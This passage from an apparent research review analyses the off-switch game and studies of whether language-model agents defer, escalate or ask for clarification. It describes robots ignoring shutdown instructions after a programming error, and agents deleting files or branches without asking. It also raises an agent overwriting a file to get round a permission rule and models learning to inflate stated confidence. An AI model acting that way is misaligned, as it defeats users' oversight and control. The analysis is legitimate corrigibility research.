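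Training can correct much of this. Yamin and colleagues trained the models to repeat their original probability and choose the action it implied. Errors fell even in subject areas outside the training data, but models trained to answer directly still made the wrong decision 16% to 43% of the time when the payoffs had an unfamiliar structure. Untrained models also rarely detected that the prompt left out a cost needed to set the threshold. When answering directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%.

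The studies also use different standards of agreement. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it acts whenever its belief is above 0.5, whatever threshold it is given. Its beliefs predict its decisions perfectly, with a concordance of 1.00. But if the instructed threshold is 0.9, it breaks the rule whenever its belief is between 0.5 and 0.9, which is 40% of the time. This model would count as consistent under Smolin and Wilder's main result and Barkan and colleagues' analysis, which fit the threshold to the model's behaviour, but not under RiskEval or Yamin and colleagues' study.

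The information a model has when it decides also affects whether its decision matches its report. The models in Barkan and colleagues' study wrote their confidence just before deciding, so they could easily make the two agree. In the medical tests, reports and decisions came from separate conversations. The models in Pal and colleagues' study were shown the market's probability only when they bet. A mismatch is the strongest evidence against a stable belief when the case, the evidence and the reasoning are the same for both the report and the decision.

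The models tested in RiskEval were fairly capable, so none of this fully explains its results. The kind of decision may matter more there. Screening a patient and not screening are both ordinary ways to complete a task, but abstaining means leaving the question in the prompt unanswered. This would also explain the contrast Wu, Tam and colleagues found between questions and pure gambles.

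## What does the off-switch game require of a robot's uncertainty?

Most of the experiments so far concern uncertainty about facts, whereas the robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about what a person wants. The game's mathematics shows which properties this uncertainty needs to make the robot defer, and therefore which properties to look for in a language model.

### The value of letting a human decide

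In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants the best outcome for the human and has three choices:

- act without asking, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0).

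A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't wait has to rely on its average estimate, and the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Deferring beats acting by the average loss it avoids when U is negative, and it beats switching off by the average benefit it keeps when U is positive. The gain is the smaller of these two amounts.

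The gain from asking is zero only if the robot is certain that the action isn't harmful, or certain that it isn't beneficial. A robot that knows an action is worth between 5 and 15 is uncertain about U, but it neither gains nor loses by asking a rational human. It therefore has no reason to bypass the human.

The human's decision also has to depend on U. If the human allowed the action at random with probability q, deferring would be worth q × E[U]. This can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0, which the robot could get by choosing for itself whether to act or switch off, so it would gain nothing by deferring.

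### When the human makes mistakes

Real people misjudge things, and some can't judge at all. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −30 otherwise, and the human judges wrongly 10% of the time. The robot's choices are then worth

- acting: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30
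- deferring: 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 30(1 − p) = 12p − 3
- switching off: 0.

Acting is best only when p is above 27/28, or about 0.964. Deferring is best between 0.25 and 0.964, and below 0.25 the robot should switch itself off. At p = 0.80, deferring is worth 6.6 and acting is worth 2, so the robot defers. If the robot wrongly believes that p is 0.99, it calculates 9.6 for acting and 8.88 for deferring, so it acts. The true probability is still 0.80, so this mistake lowers the human's average payoff by 4.6.

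The robot bypasses the human when a veto wouldn't change its decision, which explains the threshold. Acting breaks even at p = 0.75. If the robot starts at 0.80, a veto from this human lowers the probability to 0.31, so it should stop. If it starts at 0.99, a veto lowers the probability only to 0.92, so acting still looks worthwhile.

More reliable humans give the robot a reason to defer over a wider range:

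| Human's error rate | Robot switches off below | Robot acts alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.029 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.964 |
| 30% | 0.563 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A human who is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the range disappears.

If p really is 0.99, the human does better on average when the robot acts without asking, so the game doesn't count acting alone as a malfunction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a robot that infers what the human wants from the orders it receives. If its posterior (its probabilities after taking the evidence into account) is correct, the robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. The off-switch game therefore gives a robot a reason to defer under certain conditions but doesn't guarantee that it will obey.

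### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

For error-prone humans, *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from deferring is then

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value U, averaged over the robot's belief about U, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is unsure about U and the human responds strongly to U, and less reason when it strongly favours one option and expects the human to overrule it often.

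Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove the assumption of a normal distribution and allow the human's error rate to depend on U in any way. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability P that the action isn't harmful, its average value G when it isn't, its average value L when it is (a negative number), and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case, r(G) and r(L). Then

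- acting: P × G + (1 − P) × L
- deferring: P × r(G) × G + (1 − P) × (1 − r(L)) × L

With G = 10, L = −30 and both chances at 0.9, the second line gives the 12p − 3 of the example. (The theorem as printed has r(L) where it should have 1 − r(L), but the proof has the right term.)

Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into game theory by treating a person who makes mistakes as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that nobody tries to minimise their own utility. The objection doesn't affect the robot's calculation, because with two options a mistake has the same result whatever caused it. A more serious objection is that the robot in this model never learns from the human's behaviour what the human wants.

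In the signalling version, the human first sends the robot comparisons between pairs of options. The robot uses them to form a posterior over the human's utility function, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The human judges the value of each option with some random noise, so mistakes are more common the closer two options are in value.

In the worked example, the harmful outcome (−30) is further from zero than the good one (+10), so the human should be less likely to misjudge it. Suppose the human wrongly vetoes the good action 10% of the time but never allows the harmful one. The upper threshold rises only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.968, because wrong vetoes still give the robot a reason to act alone. The lower threshold falls from 0.25 to 0, because the robot has a reason to switch itself off only if the human might approve the harmful action.

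The noise also affects the comparisons the robot learns from, so an error-prone human leaves the robot less sure of what the human wants. That uncertainty strengthens the case for deferring, while the human's poorer judgment of the final decision weakens it.

Asking can also take up time. If that time is worth 1 point in the example, the threshold for acting alone falls from 0.964 to 0.929. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational human, because the answer can't be worth the time it takes. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) points out that acting without asking is sometimes desirable, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be nearly useless.

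### The belief has to be about the human's utility

Suppose a robot is about to delete some old emails. It is 99% sure that the command will work and 80% sure that the owner wants the emails gone. Deleting them is worth +10 if the owner wants them gone and −30 otherwise. If the robot bases its decision on the 99%, it will delete the emails without asking and lose the same 4.6 points on average as before. Both probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, but only the 80% is about what the owner wants.

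A robot's beliefs can be about the human's preferences and still leave out something the human cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the human's preferences depended on a set of features of each option, and the robot estimated how much each feature mattered. If the robot's model lacked some of these features, it became overconfident, obeyed less than it should have, and could even do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because it made the robot more obedient and still let it outperform one that always obeyed.

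Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them its model can explain individually. If the model fails to explain many of them, it probably lacks something important, and the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did little harm when none were.

### The belief has to drive the choice

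At p = 0.80, the action in the worked example is worth +2 on average. Suppose the robot has the right probabilities but treats this average as a known value, ignoring the possibility of harm. It then expects a human who errs 10% of the time to allow the action 90% of the time, so it values deferring at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Since this is less than 2, the robot acts without asking.

*The Off-Switch Game* notes that replacing a distribution over rewards with its average makes no difference when an agent can't learn anything more about its reward. The off-switch game is different because the human's decision gives the robot new information about the reward.

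*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot estimated a human's utility function from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three other methods kept an approximate posterior and did much better, and even the crudest led to decisions close to those of the most accurate.

A system can also represent uncertainty without using it to make decisions. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) distinguishes between knowing where a goal came from and being uncertain about the goal. An AI system might know that people wrote its objective, and even that they may have written it badly, but still pursue it as written. Its knowledge of their intentions would affect its choices only if its objective were to do what they intended.

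Clark argues that current training methods don't build in this uncertainty because they optimise behaviour against a fixed measure of reward. Clark also conjectures that AI systems usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges that the evidence doesn't establish this. Training that rewards deference could produce a system that reliably defers without any posterior over its objective. But the off-switch result wouldn't explain that system's behaviour, so it would give us no reason to expect the system to defer in unfamiliar situations.

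### The human's decision has to be able to change the belief

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make a robot immune to correction. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a robot learns a human's goals.) The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is either 0 or 1, the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The risky option then seems to be worth 2 or 54, which is more than the safe option either way.

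The faulty robot has the correct prior over θ and can learn about it from the human's instructions. But nothing it learns about θ can make the risky option look worse than the safe one, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. If θ equals 1 in half of cases, this leads to a loss of 50 points in 5% of cases. The average loss is therefore 2.5 points, more than the 2 points available in the best outcome.

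Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume a correct posterior, whereas people most need an off switch when the robot's model is wrong. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown instructions makes the expected value positive again (0.9 in this example), but only if the robot can't avoid situations where the switch works.

A robot can also lose the uncertainty that made it defer as it learns the human's preferences. This may not matter if it has learned them correctly. But *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of a robot that has become convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, and so could dismiss a request for chocolate as a mistake.

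Even a robot that learns readily from people has little reason to defer if they know less than it does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a robot has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the robot knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

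| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human can't tell whether the robot has old or new code. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. Although the human is perfectly rational, this policy gives the wrong answer about old code on both versions. The robot can raise the average payoff to 7/4 by running old code without asking and asking only about new code.

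Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human knows, and that it never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to what the robot knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less.

A robot might also learn from a shutdown instruction without following it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the harmful action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it stays on because the other action might be good. Giving the human a third response, "wait", solves the problem in this game. A human who thinks the robot may still be useful can use it, so a shutdown instruction then means that no action is worthwhile.

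*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that a robot with a source of information other than the human might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### The belief has to be accurate near the threshold

In the worked example, the robot defers for any belief between 0.25 and 0.964, so an error in its probability often doesn't change its decision. If it believes the probability is 0.80 when it is really 0.70, it defers, as it should. If it believes the probability is 0.97 when it is really 0.87, it acts alone and loses 2.64 points on average. Both beliefs are too high by 0.10 and would add equally to the expected calibration error, but only the second changes the decision.

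When overconfidence leads the robot to act alone, the expected loss is

(12p − 3) − (40p − 30) = 27 − 28p

where p is the true probability. At p = 0.95, just below the threshold, the loss is only 0.4. At 0.80 it is 4.6, and at 0.50 it is 13. The most important test of the robot's calibration is therefore how often the action turns out to be good when its belief is above 0.964. Good average calibration could hide a serious problem there.

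Underconfidence also causes losses. A robot that estimates the probability at 0.90 when it is really 0.99 asks unnecessarily and loses 0.72. One that estimates 0.20 when the true probability is 0.80 switches itself off and loses 6.6, more than the overconfident robot lost at the same true probability. However, this loss is a missed benefit, and the robot hasn't bypassed anyone. In simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the human did best on average when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making the robot more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

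The robot also needs a good estimate of how often the human is wrong. Suppose it correctly believes that p is 0.90 but thinks the human errs 30% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. Its threshold for acting alone falls to 0.875, so it acts and loses 1.8 points on average.

The data for reinforcement learning from human feedback could cause this mistake, because people often have to choose between two answers and can't decline. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that people forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently when asked again. A robot that learned from these choices could conclude that people are unreliable judges in general, and defer to them less even when they have a clear preference. Benavoli and colleagues argue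 that the robot's model should allow for incomparable options instead of treating every reversal as an error.

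## Do models hand decisions back when they are unsure what a person wants?

A coding agent can be almost certain that its new code runs and still have little idea whether the user wanted that file changed. Doubt about what a person wants is objective uncertainty. A few recent studies come close to measuring it, either by having models predict people's choices or by giving models vague instructions.

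An agent can have good reason to trust its code and still be wrong to assume that the user will like the result. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", and the agent can write a module that works exactly as requested. But the logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through, so the module would charge customers twice. Incomplete instructions seem to be common. In 100 real sessions with coding agents, 56% of users' first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary.

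### From a predicted choice to the sign of U

Researchers can't observe U, the value of an action to the human, but they often have records of what people chose. If a person approves an action exactly when U is positive, the chance that they would approve it equals the chance that U is positive. A model's confidence in its prediction of the person's choice can then stand in for its belief about the sign of U.

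People's mistakes weaken this link. If U is positive with probability p and the person chooses wrongly with probability e, the chance of approval is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With e = 0.1, an 80% chance of approval means that p is 0.875.

The sign of U also leaves out how much is at stake. Suppose asking a person who always answers correctly takes 1 point of their time, and an unwanted action does H points of harm. Acting without asking is better only when (1 − p)H is less than 1, so p must be above 1 − 1/H. The threshold is 0.967 for a harm of 30 and 0.997 for a harm of 300. A robot that is 98% sure of approval should act in the first case and ask in the second, so even a perfectly calibrated prediction of the person's choice isn't enough to decide whether to ask.

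### Eight models with the option to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models using a similar rule. A model makes a prediction, then either implements it or escalates, which means handing the decision to a person. Escalating costs labour, c_l, and implementing a wrong prediction costs c_w. If the prediction is right with probability p, implementing it costs (1 − p)c_w on average, so the model should escalate when

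p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the threshold for implementing a prediction is 75% confidence. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points would start implementing predictions that are 65% likely to be right, which is on average 1.4 times as bad as escalating.

This rule treats all errors as equally harmful, but doing something unwanted and failing to do something wanted usually cause different amounts of harm. That difference calls for two thresholds, as in medical diagnosis.

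All five tasks used large sets of real data, which the paper describes as recording human preferences. Only two of them clearly do.

| Task | What the model predicts | What this concerns |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | which of two films a user rated higher | a preference |
| Moral Machine | whom a person would have a self-driving car save | a moral preference |
| LendingClub | whether a loan application was approved | a judgement |
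| Wikipedia comments | whether crowd-workers called a comment toxic | a judgement |
| Hotel bookings | whether a guest kept or cancelled a booking | an outcome |

Even in the first two, the preferences belong to someone described in the prompt, whereas in the off-switch game they belong to the person who would take the decision back.

The researchers usually gave the model a signal, a sentence reporting how accurately a simple rule predicted similar cases, such as "lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700." They then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line gives a 50% chance of escalating. The last column of the table shows how much worse an error would have to be than escalating to justify each threshold.

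| Model | Implicit threshold | Relative cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model will escalate more than half the time even when its prediction is certain to be right. The other thresholds show differences in the models' default behavior rather than mistakes, because the prompts in this test didn't say how serious an error would be. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The fitted line is a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly as accuracy increased.

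### Inferring what a model believes about its accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without an accuracy signal, rather than asking for the estimate directly. For example, if a model escalates 30% of the time without a signal, and also 30% of the time when the signal puts its accuracy at 85%, they conclude that its own estimate is 85%.

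By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on Wikipedia comments.

This inference assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's belief about its accuracy. Having less information might also make the model more cautious, and it would then look less confident than it is.

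A model's self-estimate was a poor predictor of its threshold. Mixtral had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, but its threshold was even higher, so it would usually escalate anyway. An overconfident model can therefore hand back most decisions. With only eight models, however, this is weak evidence that self-estimates and thresholds are unrelated.

The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the Moral Machine dilemmas, with or without the signal. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju attribute this to appropriate uncertainty about questions with no correct answer. Qwen3.5-9B is the most informative case because it rarely escalated elsewhere. With the signal, it predicted 61% of the recorded choices correctly, above its usual threshold of 56%, yet it escalated 68% of the time. Something other than its expected accuracy probably made it more cautious, which could be doubt about what people want, the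 lives at stake, or training to avoid taking sides on moral questions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Teaching models when to escalate

The researchers then told two models that the penalty for implementing a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating. They scored how often each model made the better choice, which was to escalate when accuracy was below 75% and implement when it was above.

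| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows grade the models against a cost they hadn't been told, so low scores there aren't failures to follow the rule. The second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison, and there reasoning adds 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Qwen apparently had to reason before it could use the costs. These scores exclude the moral dilemmas, and content filters also kept GPT-5-mini off the film task, so its improvement doesn't include either of the tasks about preferences.

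Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked even better, using worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, calculating the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the better choice at least 98% of the time across cost ratios from 2 to 50. It scored 100% on the film task, which it was not trained on.

The prompt supplied the chance of being right, so that result doesn't show that the model had learned anything about people's taste in films. When the researchers removed the signal from the hotel and loan tasks, the score fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly, so training had taught it how to use a probability but not how to estimate one. Such a guess often does no harm when the threshold is 50% or 98%, because the right choice is the same for a wide range of accuracies.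 At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the score was only 48% to 68%.

### Asking about vague instructions

Vague instructions test objective uncertainty more directly, because the missing information is often about what the user wants. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate, at each step, both their confidence in the next action and how much the request left open. A single score can't separate the two. An agent shopping for a shirt might report low confidence because many shirts look alike or because the user hasn't named a colour, and only the second is a reason to ask the user.

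Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the tasks to make them vague. When the agent reported two numbers, it had to ask for clarification if its uncertainty about the request reached 0.5. Matsnev scored the agent with F1, which combines precision (the share of the tasks it asked about that were vague) with recall (the share of vague tasks on which it asked). On average, F1 was 0.28 higher with two numbers than in one version with a single confidence score, and 0.21 higher than in another. But the single-score versions had no rule about when to ask, which may explain some of the improvement.

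The absolute scores were modest, with an average F1 of 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. An agent that asked every time would score 0.67, since half the tasks were vague. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the vague household tasks and rarely asked about the clear ones, but it asked about only 11% of the vague shopping tasks. Going ahead may sometimes have been right, because a shopper who doesn't name a colour may not mind which one they get.

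Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, got better results by having a separate agent spot missing information. The tasks were real software issues with some details removed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8%, and one with complete instructions solved 70.4%.

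The blog post's figures also suggest that the system chose well when to ask. It asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks and solved 76.9% of the rest, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that couldn't ask. If both figures cover the same tasks, asking raised the success rate from about 44% to 66% on the tasks where the system asked questions. Some of the missing details were probably facts, such as what an error message said, so these results don't only reflect doubt about what the user wanted.

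Other studies found larger problems. Trinh, Luu and colleagues report that coding agents solved 80% to 90% of tasks within three attempts when given full information, but only about 30% when given partial information and a tool for asking a person. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models often fail to ask necessary questions under methods that let them decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's.

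A model can ask more often without getting better at judging when to ask. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods that asked at similar rates could differ a lot in how well they judged when to ask.

### When the person can't answer

Asking works only if the person knows the answer. If the agent in the payment example asked, "Should I add the retry module?", the user would say yes, because they don't know that most of the payments went through. Like the human in the partially observable off-switch game, the user lacks information that the machine could get. The agent would have to read the logs and tell the user what they contain before the user's approval meant much.

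Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks in which the simulated user didn't know some of the requirements, but the agent could work them out from the project's files or by running experiments. Success rates for eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the user's partial instructions than with complete ones. Telling the models to treat the instructions as evidence of what the user needed, not as a full specification, raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 points.

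### Danger without questions

Agents should also be quicker to ask when a mistake would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) with 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one.

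The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was limited and 64.0% when it was widespread. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, but still far too rarely. When they acted, they did only what the user intended in 67.9% of runs with a precise target and 8.6% with the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while danger alone does not.

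These agents therefore responded to some of their doubt about what the user wanted, but hardly at all to the stakes. The test of stakes was fairly weak because it had only two levels and changed only the wording of the instruction. The agents also ran in a fully autonomous mode, which may have discouraged them from asking questions.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex program and 10.5% with another program, OpenCode. A low rate of asking is therefore weak evidence that the model is sure what the user wants.

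### Deferral by an outside rule

Outside rules can also determine when an agent hands off a step in a longer task. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposed each step of a simulated household task. A program calculated the model's uncertainty from the token probabilities of the proposed action and passed the step to a larger model if the uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Passing on about 15% of steps was enough to match the larger model's success rate.

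Much of that improvement didn't depend on measuring uncertainty. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the success rate rose from 68% to 81% when the program used one of the uncertainty measures to choose which steps to send to the large model, and to 77% when it chose them at random. The researchers set the threshold based on a target number of calls to the large model, not on how much harm a mistake could do.

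Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold from costs instead. As the small model writes, a program updates the probability b that its final answer will be right. Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, and q the chance that a stronger model gets it right. At the end of the answer, handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average and keeping the answer costs (1 − b)L, so the program should hand over when

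b < q − γ/L

With q = 0.90, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Setting q to 1 gives the rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use for people, so their rule implicitly assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

This rule, like the outside rules for trivia questions, depends on a well calibrated estimate. Shaikh proves that the average loss from miscalibration at this threshold is at most L times the average error in b. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the wrong answers look like right ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the program handed over fewer answers, although it should have handed over as many as before.

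When an outside rule makes a model defer, the deferral shows only that a score crossed a threshold. It doesn't show that the model rates deferring as beneficial or would still defer without the rule. A model that decides for itself when to defer can respond to factors the score leaves out, such as the subject of a moral dilemma, but it can also fail to account for the penalties it has been given.

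Both of these systems measure doubt about success and hand over to a stronger model, so they provide no direct evidence about uncertainty over what a person wants. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to step in should depend on whether doing so would change the outcome, not on the chance of failure. A user may be no better than the agent at predicting whether code will run, but is usually much better at saying whether they want a file deleted. A rule that defers based on a single measure of uncertainty can't distinguish between these two kinds of doubt.

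## Which signal plays the part of the posterior in off-switch reasoning?

The off-switch game specifies the robot's posterior mathematically, but with a language model, someone has to decide which quantity fills that role. It could be a token probability, a stated confidence, an internal state read by a probe, or a belief inferred from many choices. The quantity must concern what the person wants, drive the model's choice, change when the person objects, and be accurate near the threshold for acting alone.

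### Who makes the decision

How much each requirement matters depends on who decides whether to defer. If the model decides, its posterior is whatever signal affects that decision, so a number with no effect on it can't be the posterior, however accurate. If an outside program decides by comparing a signal to a threshold, that signal is the posterior by design, and calibration matters most.

An outside program can use a signal that doesn't reflect anything the model believes. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes measuring a model's credence, or degree of belief, from eliciting a probability that is useful in practice. A calibrated number is enough for the second purpose, and it could even come from a different model that predicts what users want.

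Checking calibration near a high threshold takes a lot of data. In the earlier worked example (+10 for a wanted action, −30 for an unwanted one, and a user who errs 10% of the time), acting alone is best only above a probability of 27/28, or 0.964. If 27 in 28 of the actions above the threshold were wanted, 83 in a row would still be wanted about 5% of the time. An operator therefore needs to see at least 83 actions in a row without a mistake to be reasonably sure that acting alone is better. If an unwanted action did 300 points of harm, the threshold would be 0.996 and the operator would need to see about 810 such actions in a row.

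An outside rule also doesn't explain why a robot would leave its off switch alone, which was the game's original question. The rule covers only actions that pass through the program. A coding agent that needs permission to delete a file might instead overwrite it with an empty one. Whether it does still depends on how the model makes decisions.

### One deletion, four readings

Suppose a model deletes some old emails without asking. Its token probability that the user wanted them deleted was 0.99, and its stated confidence in this was 0.90. With the payoffs above, acting alone is worth 28p − 27 points more than asking, where p is the probability that the user wants the deletion. The probe reading in the table is invented.

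| Taken as the posterior | p | Gain from acting alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.99 | +0.72 | delete |
| Probe | 0.93 | −0.96 | ask |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | −1.80 | ask |
| Belief inferred from this one choice | above the model's own threshold | unknown | unknown |

The deletion is consistent with the token probability, but that doesn't show that 0.99 was the belief behind it. The model may have been 90% sure and had a threshold below 0.90. Any of these misjudgements would lower its threshold enough:

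- It puts the harm of an unwanted deletion at 5 points instead of 30 (threshold 0.818).
- It thinks the user is wrong 30% of the time instead of 10% (0.875).
- It counts interrupting the user as a cost of 2 points (0.893).

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes the same ambiguity in medicine. An agent that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis or reluctant to burden the patient.

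### Token probabilities

An experimenter can ask "Does the user want these emails deleted?" and read the probability the model assigns to "Yes". This number doesn't depend on which answer the model samples, and on factual questions, token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

When a model chooses between "delete" and "ask", the probabilities of those words determine what it does. They combine the model's belief with its threshold for acting, so they differ from the belief itself, though the two are easy to confuse. A probability of 0.99 for "delete" could come from a 90% belief and little concern about harm.

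The main difficulty is converting the probability of a word into a degree of belief about a state of affairs. Keeling and Street show that the obvious methods fail. The probability of "Yes" alone leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those in still leaves some probability on irrelevant words, so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1. Dividing each total by their sum fixes that, but ignores words such as "probably", which also express a degree of belief.

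When the threshold for deleting without asking is high, the decision can depend on how word probabilities are converted into a probability of yes. Suppose "Yes" and its synonyms have a total probability of 0.90, "No" has 0.02, "Probably" has 0.06 and irrelevant words have the remaining 0.02. If the model uses 0.90 directly, it should ask. Dividing 0.90 by the total for yes and no gives 0.978, so it should delete. If "Probably" is also included and counts as 80% of a yes, the result is 0.967 and the model should delete, but if it counts as 70%, the result is 0.961 and the model should ask. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

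If an outside rule makes the decision, this is only a practical problem, because the operator can try several conversions and keep the one best calibrated on users' actual wishes. But if the model makes the decision, good calibration doesn't show that the model uses the resulting number.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence avoids the conversion problem because whoever asks for it can specify exactly what the number refers to. A user can also read the answer and dispute it. In the strongest models, a single stated probability predicts decisions nearly as well as a belief inferred from many answers.

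Keeling and Street object that the stated number depends partly on chance, because the program samples it. If a model outputs 90% in seven runs out of ten and 99% in the other three, a rule with a threshold of 0.964 would let it delete the emails in three runs and make it ask in seven. Averaging the ten answers gives 0.927, so the rule would always make it ask. Averaging removes most of the noise, but Keeling and Street note that nobody has explained why the distribution of answers should reveal a credence.

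The concern about imitation is harder to answer. A model trained on human writing may say "90%" because people say that in similar passages. Researchers can encourage people to report honestly by paying them for accurate forecasts under a proper scoring rule, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Training a model with such a rule changes the model instead of drawing out a belief it already had.

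The most serious objection to treating stated confidence as the model's own posterior is that it often omits information the model uses in its decision. Stated confidence may also reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Despite both problems, an operator can use the number in an outside rule if it is well calibrated, but that use could affect later training. If developers reward completed tasks and the rule allows only actions with high stated confidence, the model could learn to state higher numbers.

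### A probe for what the user wants

A probe is the most direct way to look for the state that drives the decision, because researchers can change the activations it reads and see whether the choice changes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling such a state a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
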